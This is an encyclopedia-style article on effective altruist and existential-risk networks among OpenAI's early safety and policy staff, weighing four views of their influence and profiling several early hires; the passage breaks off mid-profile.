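# Effective altruist networks in OpenAI's early safety and policy teams, 2016 to 2020

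## OpenAI, effective altruism and the existential-risk institutes around 2016

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory in San Francisco. Many of the people it hired between 2016 and 2020 to work on AI safety and policy had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Others had ties to two institutions close to the movement, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the funder Open Philanthropy. Safety here means preventing AI systems from causing serious unintended harm. It includes alignment, which means making systems pursue what people intend. Several of these employees left in late 2020 and early 2021, and some of them founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors.

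People still disagree about what this network did inside OpenAI. To follow the disagreement, readers need to know what the laboratory was at the start, why effective altruists came to care about AI, and who worked where.

### OpenAI at its start

On 11 December 2015, OpenAI announced its goal of advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole, without needing to earn a financial return (OpenAI, 2015). Elon Musk and Sam Altman were co-chairs. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher, was research director, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Seven other engineers and scientists completed the founding staff. Musk, Altman, Brockman, Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston, Peter Thiel and three organisations together committed $1 billion, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it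 in the first few years. The founders also promised to encourage researchers to publish and to share any patents with the world.

The founders wrote little about risk in the announcement. They said that human-level AI could greatly benefit or damage society and that its arrival was hard to predict, but they mentioned no safety team. In *OpenAI Announced*, Ariel Conn (2015) reposted the text the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In Conn's copy, the founders want AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's site lacks the word "safely". One word is weak evidence, but it suggests that some concern with safety came before the safety hires of 2016 and later.

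Those hires were few at first. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Robert Wiblin (2017) interviewed one of them at OpenAI's office in July 2017. Amodei, a physicist by training who had worked at Baidu and Google, had joined around July 2016. He said OpenAI had about 55 staff. The technical safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, with a third person due within weeks, and it also did a little work on how AI laboratories might cooperate with one another and with policymakers. Amodei thought a large fraction of his colleagues had in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. He said most of them supported safety work but differed widely on how much useful work anyone could do yet. He said the main donors at that point were Musk, Altman and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose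 foundation paid for Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

### Effective altruism and its turn towards AI

In *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) divides the movement's work into an intellectual project, which uses evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with given resources, and a practical project, which acts on the answer. "Good" provisionally means everyone's wellbeing, counted equally. The definition obliges no one to give and specifies no cause, so someone could accept it while funding malaria nets one year and AI research the next.

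The movement began with a focus on poverty. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours followed in October 2011, according to the *Timeline of effective altruism*. That December, seventeen people voted to call the umbrella body for the two organisations the "Centre for Effective Altruism", which gave the movement its name.

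The argument that led from malaria to AI was roughly an extension of reasoning about cost-effectiveness. Ord had shown that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude, so a donor who chooses badly can lose 99% of the good the money could have done. Choosing the right cause may therefore matter more than giving generously. Effective altruists applied this reasoning to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. About 7.4 billion people were alive in 2016, so a project that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million would save 7,400 lives in expectation. If future people count as much as present ones, the figure is vastly larger. The argument's weak point is the one-in-a-million estimate, because nobody can measure whether a given project lowered the chance by that much, lowered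 it by a thousandth as much, or raised it.

Nick Bostrom, who directed the Future of Humanity Institute, made the case that AI was a risk of this kind. He began a book on existential risk in general in 2009, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, according to Anders Sandberg (2024) in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*. Two of the main claims of that book, *Superintelligence* (2014), are that high intelligence does not guarantee good aims, and that systems with very different aims would still have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. Musk, one of OpenAI's future co-chairs, praised the book in public, and Altman, the other, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the subject, according to Tom Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.

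In January 2015, eleven months before OpenAI launched, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers in Puerto Rico. Musk and Bostrom spoke in the same session, on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. The group photograph in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) includes Musk, Sutskever and Christiano along with Bostrom, Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the dangers of AI. The photograph is evidence of little more than acquaintance, since many of the others in it were university professors or staff of Google and DeepMind. Musk and Sutskever could have become interested in AI risk through the conference or Bostrom's book without joining any group.

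Larger funding came the next year. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy, which he ran, would make these risks a major priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, would arrive within twenty years. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, but he argued that the problem deserved attention because the stakes were large and few people were working on it. Karnofsky had long doubted that anyone could do useful work on such a distant technology, and he still acknowledged that the effort might prove futile. He also worried that he was in an "echo chamber", with his closest advisers and the EA community reinforcing his views.

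Only part of the movement's money and attention shifted to AI risk. According to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*, by March 2019 Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on AI risk, half of it in a single grant to Georgetown University, and more than $327 million to global health and development.

### The organisations and the people who moved among them

The oldest of these organisations is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute to build a "friendly" self-improving AI, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. By the mid-2010s its researchers were doing mathematical work on how an advanced AI might reason and hold safe goals. Amodei told Wiblin that he disagreed with people there who thought catastrophe was the default outcome, or that avoiding it required solving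 an extremely hard mathematical problem. People who shared the worry about AI and knew one another well could still disagree about how likely catastrophe was and how to prevent it.

Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risk. It had three salaried researchers besides him in its first years and around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy became its most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI closed in April 2024 after years of friction with the university. Sandberg, who worked there almost from the beginning, says ideas passed in both directions between FHI and effective altruism. But FHI and MIRI are both older than the movement's name, so working at either does not by itself make someone an effective altruist.

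Allan Dafoe set up the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) within FHI in 2017 to study how governments and companies should manage the arrival of powerful AI. It became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021 to operate independently.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, came out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It funded much of the other organisations' work.

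80,000 Hours publishes career advice and interviews and coaches individuals. It openly helped OpenAI recruit. On the page for Wiblin's interview with Amodei, it told readers that OpenAI's safety team was hiring and invited them to get in touch, and the second half of the interview covered how to train for such a job. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study, treats career advice and web forums as one of four ways the field's ideas developed and spread, the others being forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

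People moved easily among these organisations. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists Daniel Dewey, in its biographies of the Puerto Rico participants, as a research fellow at FHI. Karnofsky notes that Dewey had also worked for the Future of Life Institute and been a research associate of MIRI. In his talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey spoke as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Open Philanthropy made grants to both FHI and MIRI that year, so its specialist on AI risk had come from the small community it was funding. Niel Bowerman, one of the seventeen who voted on the movement's name, was FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017. Ord worked at FHI while helping to lead the movement he had co-founded.

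Karnofsky observed in 2016 that most organisations focused on risks from advanced AI had connections to the EA community, and that few of their people had much experience in mainstream machine learning. An AI laboratory that wanted staff who had already thought about those risks had few candidates to choose from, and many of them had EA ties. Some overlap between OpenAI's safety staff and the movement would have arisen even if nobody had sought it.

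### What counts as a tie

"Connected to effective altruism" can describe a movement organiser or someone who once shared a flat with one. The table sets out four grades of connection, with invented people as examples.

| Grade of tie | What the public record shows | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-described | The person claims membership of EA, or credits EA with bringing them to the work | A researcher writes on a forum that a talk on effective giving led her to leave finance for AI safety |
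| Institutional | The person held a post or advisory role in one of the movement's organisations, at an Oxford institute or at Open Philanthropy | A policy analyst spent a year as a fellow at FHI and has never discussed EA in public |
| Social | Friends or household only | An engineer rents a room from an Open Philanthropy employee |
| No public tie found | None of the above | A roboticist joins a safety team from industry, and his published writing and interviews mention none of these organisations |

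One person can have several ties. Cullen O'Keefe (2020), in *I'm Cullen O'Keefe, a Policy Researcher at OpenAI, AMA*, called himself an "enthusiastic member of the EA community" and was also an affiliate of GovAI. The last grade describes only what a search found, so it can miss private ties. For example, the roboticist may have given a tenth of his salary to charity for years without telling anyone.

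Working on AI risk does not count as a tie to effective altruism. If it did, every safety researcher at OpenAI would have a tie by definition, and the finding that many of them had ties would be trivial.

In the comments on O'Keefe's thread, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator who became founding executive director of a sister institute at Cambridge, distinguished "thick" from "thin" EA. He was discussing how effective altruists should deal with the social justice movement, but the distinction is useful here too. Thick EA consists of people who identify with the movement, see themselves as part of a strong social and intellectual community, and are influenced by its leaders. Thin EA includes people who work on the same causes by compatible methods, draw on EA ideas among others, or are friendly to its goals, without making it a core part of their identity. He thought the thin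 group was reasonably large.

The distinction between thick and thin members does not correspond neatly to the grades. The hypothetical FHI fellow has a solid institutional tie but may be a thin member, while a committed member who never posts in public may leave no trace. The distinction matters most for claims about influence. A claim that the effective altruism movement steered OpenAI requires thick members, people who were guided by that community. Thin members, or even people with no tie to the movement, are enough to support the claim that people worried about existential risk shaped OpenAI.

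What people wrote about their own ties to effective altruism in 2017 or 2020 is better evidence than what anyone writes about those ties today, because people now have reasons to play down an old connection and their opponents have reasons to exaggerate it. Forlini describes Trump administration officials attacking effective altruism by name in September 2026, with the Department of War posting the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism".

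### Timeline, 2015 to early 2021

The entries on OpenAI's models and on the departures follow the *Timeline of AI safety*.

- **2–5 January 2015:** The Future of Life Institute holds its AI conference in Puerto Rico.
- **11 December 2015:** Brockman and Sutskever announce OpenAI.
- **6 May 2016:** Open Philanthropy publishes Karnofsky's post making AI risk a major priority.
- **June 2016:** Amodei, Christiano and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, on ways in which machine-learning systems can behave dangerously.
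- **Around July 2016:** Amodei joins OpenAI.
- **2017:** Open Philanthropy makes a $30 million grant to OpenAI.
- **2017:** Dafoe sets up the Governance of AI Program at FHI.
- **21 July 2017:** 80,000 Hours publishes Wiblin's interview with Amodei.
- **2018:** Researchers from FHI, OpenAI and elsewhere publish a report on the malicious use of AI.
- **2019:** OpenAI unveils the language model GPT-2 but at first withholds the full version.
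- **2020:** OpenAI unveils GPT-3, its successor.
- **Late 2020 to early 2021:** Amodei, Christiano and others leave OpenAI; Anthropic and Christiano's Alignment Research Center both start in 2021.

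## Four views of what the network did

Most people who have written about OpenAI's early safety and policy staff accept that many of them came from a small world. They disagree about whether that mattered and whether it did any good. Four positions cover most of the argument:

- Influence from inside: people worried about AI risk were right to be early and senior at a leading laboratory.
- Talent, not a movement: OpenAI hired able researchers and specialists who shared a concern, and the EA label misleads.
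- Help to a race: the network gave a risky laboratory talent, money and respectability.
- A narrow circle: a small, like-minded group defined "safety" around distant catastrophe and crowded out present harms.

Much of the argument is recent. Some of it is about Anthropic or AI companies in general and applies to the OpenAI of 2016 to 2020 only by extension.

### Influence from inside

Someone will probably build very powerful AI whether or not the people who fear it take part. The company that builds it will have to decide, under commercial pressure, what to test, what to publish and when to stop. Those decisions should go better if some of the people making them have thought about the dangers for years. Joining early also helps, because a laboratory of 55 people has fewer settled habits than one of several thousand.

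Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy gave part of the reasoning in an 80,000 Hours interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). He said that neither governments nor corporations have an incentive to worry about very unlikely worst cases. If he was right, a company will attend to such cases only when somebody inside it cares about them for other reasons.

Karnofsky later defended Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, which came with a board seat, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *History's most important century*. He conceded that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company he would otherwise expect in its place. He called it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been a negative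 force. He treated the grant as a separate question, because much of its purpose was to give Open Philanthropy a part in early decisions.

80,000 Hours turned the same idea into career advice. Its profile *Long term AI policy strategy research and implementation* lists a job at a top AI company, "especially DeepMind and OpenAI", among the common early steps, and warns that it is easy to make things worse by accident. Miles Brundage, who later joined OpenAI's policy staff, had written an earlier guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*, as a researcher at FHI, with help from the 80,000 Hours team. Wiblin (2017) introduced that guide to listeners in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. He raised two issues that someone in a senior post at a laboratory could hope to affect: who would decide when a smarter-than-human system was safe to deploy, and how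 to discourage an organisation from deploying too soon for fear of a competitor.

Karnofsky also had a longer-term aim. In EA Global's *Holden Karnofsky Fireside Chat* (2018), he described fellowships for promising young AI scientists and hoped they would help make it common knowledge in the field that safety was "a good career move". If ambitious researchers came to see it that way, laboratories would find safety work easier to staff, and it would no longer depend on a few people with unusual convictions.

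People still act on this view. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained his move from the funder to Anthropic, where he would help design the character of its Claude models. Paul Christiano, one of OpenAI's first safety researchers, returned in September 2026 to join its nonprofit board. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, and a committee of its board oversees safety. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He joined because he believed OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

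The case for working inside the company does not require a good opinion of it. That makes the case hard to refute, but the same reasoning could justify joining almost any dangerous enterprise and staying indefinitely. Anyone who relies on it needs a way to tell when influence has failed. Christiano at least names a standard, asking the world to judge AI developers by behaviour and results that outsiders can verify.

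### Talent, not a movement

One view is that a shared worry about AI risk explains the overlap between effective altruists and OpenAI's early safety and policy teams, and that membership of the movement adds little to the explanation. Dario Amodei had already worked at Baidu and Google, so a laboratory could want to hire him without knowing anything about effective altruism. People who take this view would say much the same of the policy staff, since there were few candidates.

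Effective altruism is also poorly suited to directing anyone. It has no leader or spokesperson, according to *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP that eNCA published. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP it would be false to say that "EA is AI safety", although AI safety now gets the most emphasis. The movement's members also disagree about the laboratories. In the comments on *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a 2025 post on the movement's online forum, an Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist pointed out that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with EA. If effective altruists both staff a company and are among its strongest opponents, the movement's wishes are a poor explanation of what the company does.

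The talent view leaves out where the shared concern came from. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours were putting money and effort into spreading it. A machine-learning student could have read the career guides in 2017, taken advice from the people who wrote them, and applied to OpenAI without ever calling herself an effective altruist. She would count as talent, but the movement would still be partly responsible for her being there.

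### Help to a race

Many of the critics who make this charge fear catastrophe as much as the people they criticise. They think OpenAI was hurrying to build the technology it warned about, and that effective altruists helped it do so through skilled research on its models and donations. The respectability they gave OpenAI may have mattered more than either. A graduate who was unsure whether it was right to work there could see that the movement's largest funder had backed it and that people she admired had taken jobs there.

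The cohort could have increased the overall risk even if it acted in good faith and did good safety work. Suppose it made OpenAI's systems a tenth less likely to cause a disaster, but also brought powerful AI a year closer at OpenAI and at four rivals racing to keep up. Only OpenAI's systems would be safer, while all five companies would have a year less to make theirs safe. Whether the overall risk rose would depend on how much that extra year would have reduced it, and people who agree on everything else can disagree about that.

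Some effective altruists had doubts of this kind early on. The forum's page on *OpenAI* lists a question from October 2021, a year before ChatGPT: "Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI? At what point would you start?" Later criticism was angrier. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a campaigner addressed forum readers who still hoped to guide AI companies from inside, told them that many of them had once believed the same about OpenAI, and called them fools. One reader replied that he had given $30,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, and objected to being lumped in with people who build it. Another cited a survey in which only 5% of the forum's users wanted to accelerate AI. These replies fairly defend most effective altruists but don't answer the charge about OpenAI, because a few dozen well-placed people could have sped up the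 race even if everyone else disapproved.

The charge has since widened to the whole movement. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement is now too close to AI companies and too willing to let AI take over from people, and wants humanists to lead instead. A commenter on the 2025 forum post about Anthropic suggested that people might go easy on the company because their current or hoped-for funders own part of it, even if no funder ever punished a critic. In OpenAI's early years, the equivalent ties would have been mostly a grant, friendships and the prospect of a job. Those ties are weaker than billions of dollars in shares, so the argument is somewhat less convincing when applied to 2017.

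### A narrow circle

The journalist Karen Hao gives the fullest version of the fourth view in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She writes that many in OpenAI's "Safety clan" were early effective altruists, and that the movement spread the same idea of AI safety that OpenAI had held from the start, which centred on rogue AI. By her account, effective altruists in Silicon Valley largely worked, lived and socialised with one another, and their vocabulary then spread through the industry. It included "AI timeline", for how soon someone expects the major milestones, and "p(doom)", for how likely they think catastrophe is.

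The way effective altruists calculate extinction risk helps explain why present harms would get less attention. If a government system is certain to accuse 10,000 innocent people of benefit fraud, and a future system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, the effective altruist method counts the second risk as about 8,000 deaths. Most people would consider those deaths worse than the false accusations, even before counting future generations. A safety team that reasoned this way could neglect the accused without malice. Hao objects that the method gives great weight to extinction risks however improbable they are.

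Some evidence that the network was narrow comes from its own members. Karnofsky told the EA Global audience in 2018 that the community was very heavy on "philosopher types, economist types and computer programmer types", and wished for more variety. Wiblin's list of the people behind 80,000 Hours' profile of AI risk included Bostrom and Brundage of FHI, the executive director of MIRI, Dewey of Open Philanthropy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the field's largest donors. Wiblin also consulted an unnamed professor of computer science and several other researchers, so he did not rely entirely on the network. But readers who chose a career based on the profile were still getting advice mainly from people who already thought the problem urgent.

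Researchers in AI ethics, a field that studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, made a similar complaint before Hao's book appeared. Timnit Gebru, one of the best known of them, argued in *Effective altruism is pushing a dangerous brand of AI safety* that wealthy effective altruists were spending money to prevent an imagined apocalypse. Gebru also blamed the movement for "creating a race to proliferate harmful systems", which overlaps with the charge about the race. AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that works on the present and near-future effects of AI, takes a milder view. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks deserve attention but rejects AGI as the sole focus, arguing that highly capable models already need urgent governance.

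In a related complaint, Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) that the movement's giving increasingly goes to other effective altruists. Robinson answers in the eNCA article that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Both could be right, because the movement could give most of its money to global health and development and still give most of its AI funding to other effective altruists.

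Hao's account is strongest on the years after the cohort left. The chapter describes online forums urging adherents to take jobs at laboratories that needed watching, and new arrivals replenishing OpenAI's safety staff, in 2021 and 2022, when EA-linked funding for AI safety passed $100 million a year. For the earlier period, it includes the remark about early adherents but gives no count. The claim that safety work "crowded out" work on present harms also needs more support than evidence that OpenAI did not do that work. Someone would have to show that OpenAI would have assigned people to it if the safety team had not been there.

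### The quarrel over the label

Being called an effective altruist carried little risk to a person's reputation in 2017, but it became damaging after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of the movement and was later convicted of fraud. Hao writes that many people in the technology industry quickly dropped the label but kept the friendships, values and vocabulary.

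OpenAI said in 2023 that no member of its board was an effective altruist. One member, Tasha McCauley, also sat on the board of Effective Ventures, a charity at the centre of the movement, so the statement could be true only of how the directors described themselves. In November of that year the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. A commenter on the forum thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* cited press reports that some at OpenAI had already wanted effective altruists off the board, partly so that the press would not portray the company as "a bunch of effective altruists". Effective altruists still disagree about whether the dismissal was about effective altruism. Those who say it was not point out that Adam D'Angelo, whose vote was necessary, had no known connection with the movement, and that the board accused Altman of dishonesty.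 Others reply that, whatever started the fight, both sides soon treated it as a referendum on effective altruism and AI safety.

The sharpest exchange concerned Anthropic. In early 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told *Wired* that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term, and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, another early employee who had previously worked on OpenAI's policy staff, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that it was "not a theme of the organization". *Anthropic is not being consistently candid* listed connections to effective altruism alongside these remarks. Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother and Anthropic's chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, and Askell was the 67th. Dario had shared a house with Karnofsky and Christiano while he and Christiano were advising Open Philanthropy.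 Karnofsky is Daniela's husband, and a commenter quoted the couple's 2017 wedding page, which said "We are both excited about effective altruism".

The post objected to the suggestion that the Amodeis had little connection to effective altruism, and its list is persuasive on that point. It did not claim that they had to call themselves effective altruists. Daniela Amodei later described her position better, comparing it to overlapping with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation. That position is coherent, and it may be true of both siblings today. For the years at OpenAI, though, the wedding page is stronger evidence than the *Wired* interview, because Daniela had no reason in 2017 to exaggerate her enthusiasm.

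By autumn 2026, some people were avoiding the effective altruism (EA) label while critics were applying it to organizations involved in AI. AFP reported that Dario Amodei now distances himself from the movement, though many consider him a key figure in its early days. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described groups tied to EA as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher regulation. Forlini notes that critics see the administration's attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI risk. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written by someone inside the movement, complains of a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety. A count of effective altruists at a laboratory could therefore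 fall even if nobody left or changed their mind.

### Which views can be true together

The talent view combines two claims. The first is that the label misleads, which is compatible with all the other views. Hao could drop the words "effective altruism" and still argue that a narrow circle set the agenda. The second is that OpenAI would have hired much the same people, who would have done much the same work, if the movement had never existed. This conflicts with the other views because it leaves the movement little credit or blame.

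Those who favour influencing OpenAI from inside and those who think the network helped fuel a race agree that it made a difference, but disagree about whether the difference was good. Both could be partly right, since the cohort could have made OpenAI more careful while making its competitors faster. Karnofsky's defence allows for this, because he counted speed as a downside.

The narrow-circle view is compatible with either of them. If effective altruists gained real influence over what OpenAI meant by safety, people who wanted that influence would count it as a success, and Hao and Gebru would object to it. Someone could also think that the cohort chose the right problem, neglected present harms, and helped start a race.

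### What would settle it

A list of the two teams' members, graded by the strength of their ties to effective altruism, would help show how much of the teams the network supplied. The talent view would be harder to hold if most members had posts in EA organisations or described themselves as effective altruists, and easier if most had only social ties or no public tie. A high share of members with strong ties would not be enough on its own to reject the talent view, but it would be stronger evidence if safety staff at other laboratories, hired from the same small pool at the same time, had fewer such ties.

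How OpenAI found its researchers is more direct evidence. If it found a researcher through a former co-author at Google, that supports the talent view, even if she gives a tenth of her salary to charity. If she came through an 80,000 Hours adviser or was recommended by someone at Open Philanthropy, that is evidence that the network did some of the recruiting. If both happened, it matters whether she would have got the job without the network's introduction.

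The grant may have given Open Philanthropy influence over OpenAI, made OpenAI more respectable, or done very little. People who believe in influence from inside need evidence of decisions that went differently because Open Philanthropy had a seat on the board. Critics who think the grant helped fuel an AI race would look for recruits or donors who came because it reassured them. If there is no evidence of either, the grant may have mattered less than both sides think.

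Projects that OpenAI began after the cohort arrived, and publication rules that remained after it left, would support the case for influence. If laboratories without such staff did the same things at about the same time, that would support the talent view. Evidence for the narrow-circle charge would include proposals for work on bias or misuse that the safety team turned down, or posts given to research on distant risks when other work also needed them. Substantial work by the cohort on present harms would count against the charge.

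Whether the network slowed the race or sped it up is the hardest question, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened if these people had worked elsewhere. Delayed releases and safety methods that rivals adopted would support the defenders of influence. Signs that safety research improved products or prompted competitors to hurry would support the critics. Some evidence will support both sides. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system on people's comparisons of its outputs, began at OpenAI as safety work and later helped make chatbots commercially useful. Christiano, who helped develop it, has weighed both effects. Even a firm answer would do little to change the narrow-circle critics' view, because a slower race would not by itself help people whom existing systems already harm.

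## Safety researchers: their ties and how they were hired

In July 2017 OpenAI's technical safety team consisted of Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both of whom had advised Open Philanthropy. By 2020 OpenAI had four safety teams. Some of their members had come to AI through effective altruism or had worked for Open Philanthropy. Others knew OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, or simply applied.

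The grades below describe each person's ties when they were hired. Later ties can't explain why someone got a job, and counting them would make the network look bigger than it was. The table has separate columns for ties and how each person was hired, because having a tie didn't necessarily lead to the job.

### Dario Amodei

Amodei's links to the movement's organisations go back further than those of anyone else here. In a guest post on GiveWell's blog (GiveWell, 2010), he explained how he chose a charity for his 2009 donation after several in-depth conversations with GiveWell's staff. His friend Chris Olah, who also later joined OpenAI, said in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree* that Amodei, then a graduate student, was giving GiveWell "probably a fiscally irresponsible amount" of his stipend, and that this was how he met Holden Karnofsky.

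In a January 2014 blog post, GiveWell (2014) called Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, an informal scientific adviser who suggested reading and made introductions. GiveWell's (2014) notes from a meeting with the biochemist Bruce Alberts list him as "Scientific Advisor, GiveWell", alongside Karnofsky and Cari Tuna. The meeting was about science policy, not AI. But Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Tuna's foundation, so Amodei had an institutional tie more than two years before he joined OpenAI.

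His career in AI seems to have owed little to that tie. The newsletter Big Technology (2025) traced it through interviews with him and his colleagues. Andrew Ng, who was building a research team at Baidu, approached Amodei in 2014. The team was unsure about an applicant from biology until one member, Greg Diamos, read the code Amodei had written at Stanford and urged the others to hire him. Later Elon Musk invited Amodei and other leading AI researchers to the dinner in Menlo Park that led to OpenAI. Amodei considered joining but had doubts about such a new organisation, so he went to Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. After ten months there, he changed his mind and joined OpenAI.

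That hesitation counts against the idea that he joined as part of a plan to put effective altruists inside the laboratory. Someone with such a plan would probably have taken the chance to be there from the start. The reasons for joining that he gave Wiblin a year later could also have come from a researcher who had never heard of effective altruism: OpenAI had talented researchers, and it was a good place to think about safety alongside AI research that was already happening.

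The network may still have influenced what Amodei wanted to work on. He told Wiblin he had known the AI safety community's work for some time and found it too abstract to act on. He also knew some of its members early. GiveWell's conversation notes *Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano, Nick Conley, David Dalrymple, Yoni Donner, Kristen Fortney* (2012) list Amodei, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt among the participants. In 2016 those three and three others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which tried to turn the community's worries into problems that machine-learning researchers could study.

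Amodei became a research director and then, according to his website, vice president of research. He left in December 2020. He mentioned in passing to Wiblin that he had not been much involved in OpenAI's hiring, "except on the safety side".

### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. He had earlier ties to FHI and MIRI, but his advisory work for Open Philanthropy is enough to grade his ties as institutional.

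Some of his contact with Open Philanthropy was public. Its *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015) summarises a conversation from his time as a doctoral student at Berkeley. He thought faster AI progress might leave society less prepared, but he also saw opposing considerations and was highly uncertain about the overall effect. He thought a funder worried about safety would probably reduce the risk by paying for AI research, even research that might speed up the technology, because the funder's involvement could make the whole field more concerned with safety. He also favoured bringing more talented researchers into the field. These views would have supported working at an AI laboratory in 2017.

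Christiano probably came to OpenAI through Amodei. The two had shared a house and written *Concrete Problems* together, and by mid-2017 they were the whole safety team. The order of events suggests this connection but doesn't show that friendship got Christiano the job. Amodei told Wiblin that Christiano was probably one of the people who had done most to promote clear thinking about the problem and connect it to current AI. A laboratory that wanted an alignment researcher would have considered him a leading candidate even if he had never lived with anyone there. His hiring is therefore consistent with both the network and the talent explanations, and isn't evidence for one over the other.

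### Daniel Ziegler

Ziegler is the clearest example of someone the movement brought to safety work. In November 2018, Wiblin and Harris (2018) published *PhD or programming?*, an interview with him and Catherine Olsson, another engineer who had worked at OpenAI. Ziegler said he "really came to AI and AI safety in particular through effective altruism". He had studied computer science at MIT and, near the end of his degree, asked himself which careers would let him have an impact on the world. He was speaking to an audience interested in effective altruism, which may have encouraged him to mention it. But he made the statement within months of joining OpenAI, before the label had become a liability, so his grade is self-described.

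Ziegler first planned an academic career. Stanford accepted him for a doctorate in machine learning, although he had almost no experience in the subject. His undergraduate research had been in formal verification, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose data. He went on leave from the doctorate after two weeks. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on, and although he wanted to work on AI safety, he had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference.

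After a couple of months off, during which he helped with a project at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, he applied to OpenAI and MIRI. He spent about six weeks preparing for the OpenAI interview. He and a housemate worked through a list of about fifty important papers on deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, reading one or two a day. He reproduced a handful in code, sometimes working twelve hours a day until the programs ran properly. Josh Achiam, a researcher on the team he hoped to join, had compiled the list.

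Both organisations offered him a job. He chose OpenAI because he thought its safety team had the most promising approach, and because as an engineer he could contribute to other people's research plan without inventing one. He started around mid-2018.

Effective altruism gave Ziegler a reason to apply, and he passed the interview by practising the work it tested. MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the network, also made him an offer. Its methods were very different from OpenAI's, which suggests that the movement drew people towards AI safety in general. The offer also shows that OpenAI was competing with MIRI for recruits.

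### Catherine Olsson

Olsson also studied at MIT and left a doctorate, in computational neuroscience at New York University. She had expected to move to a dull data-science job. Instead she wrote to Brockman, whom she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether his new company had any openings, and he replied that it was hiring software engineers.

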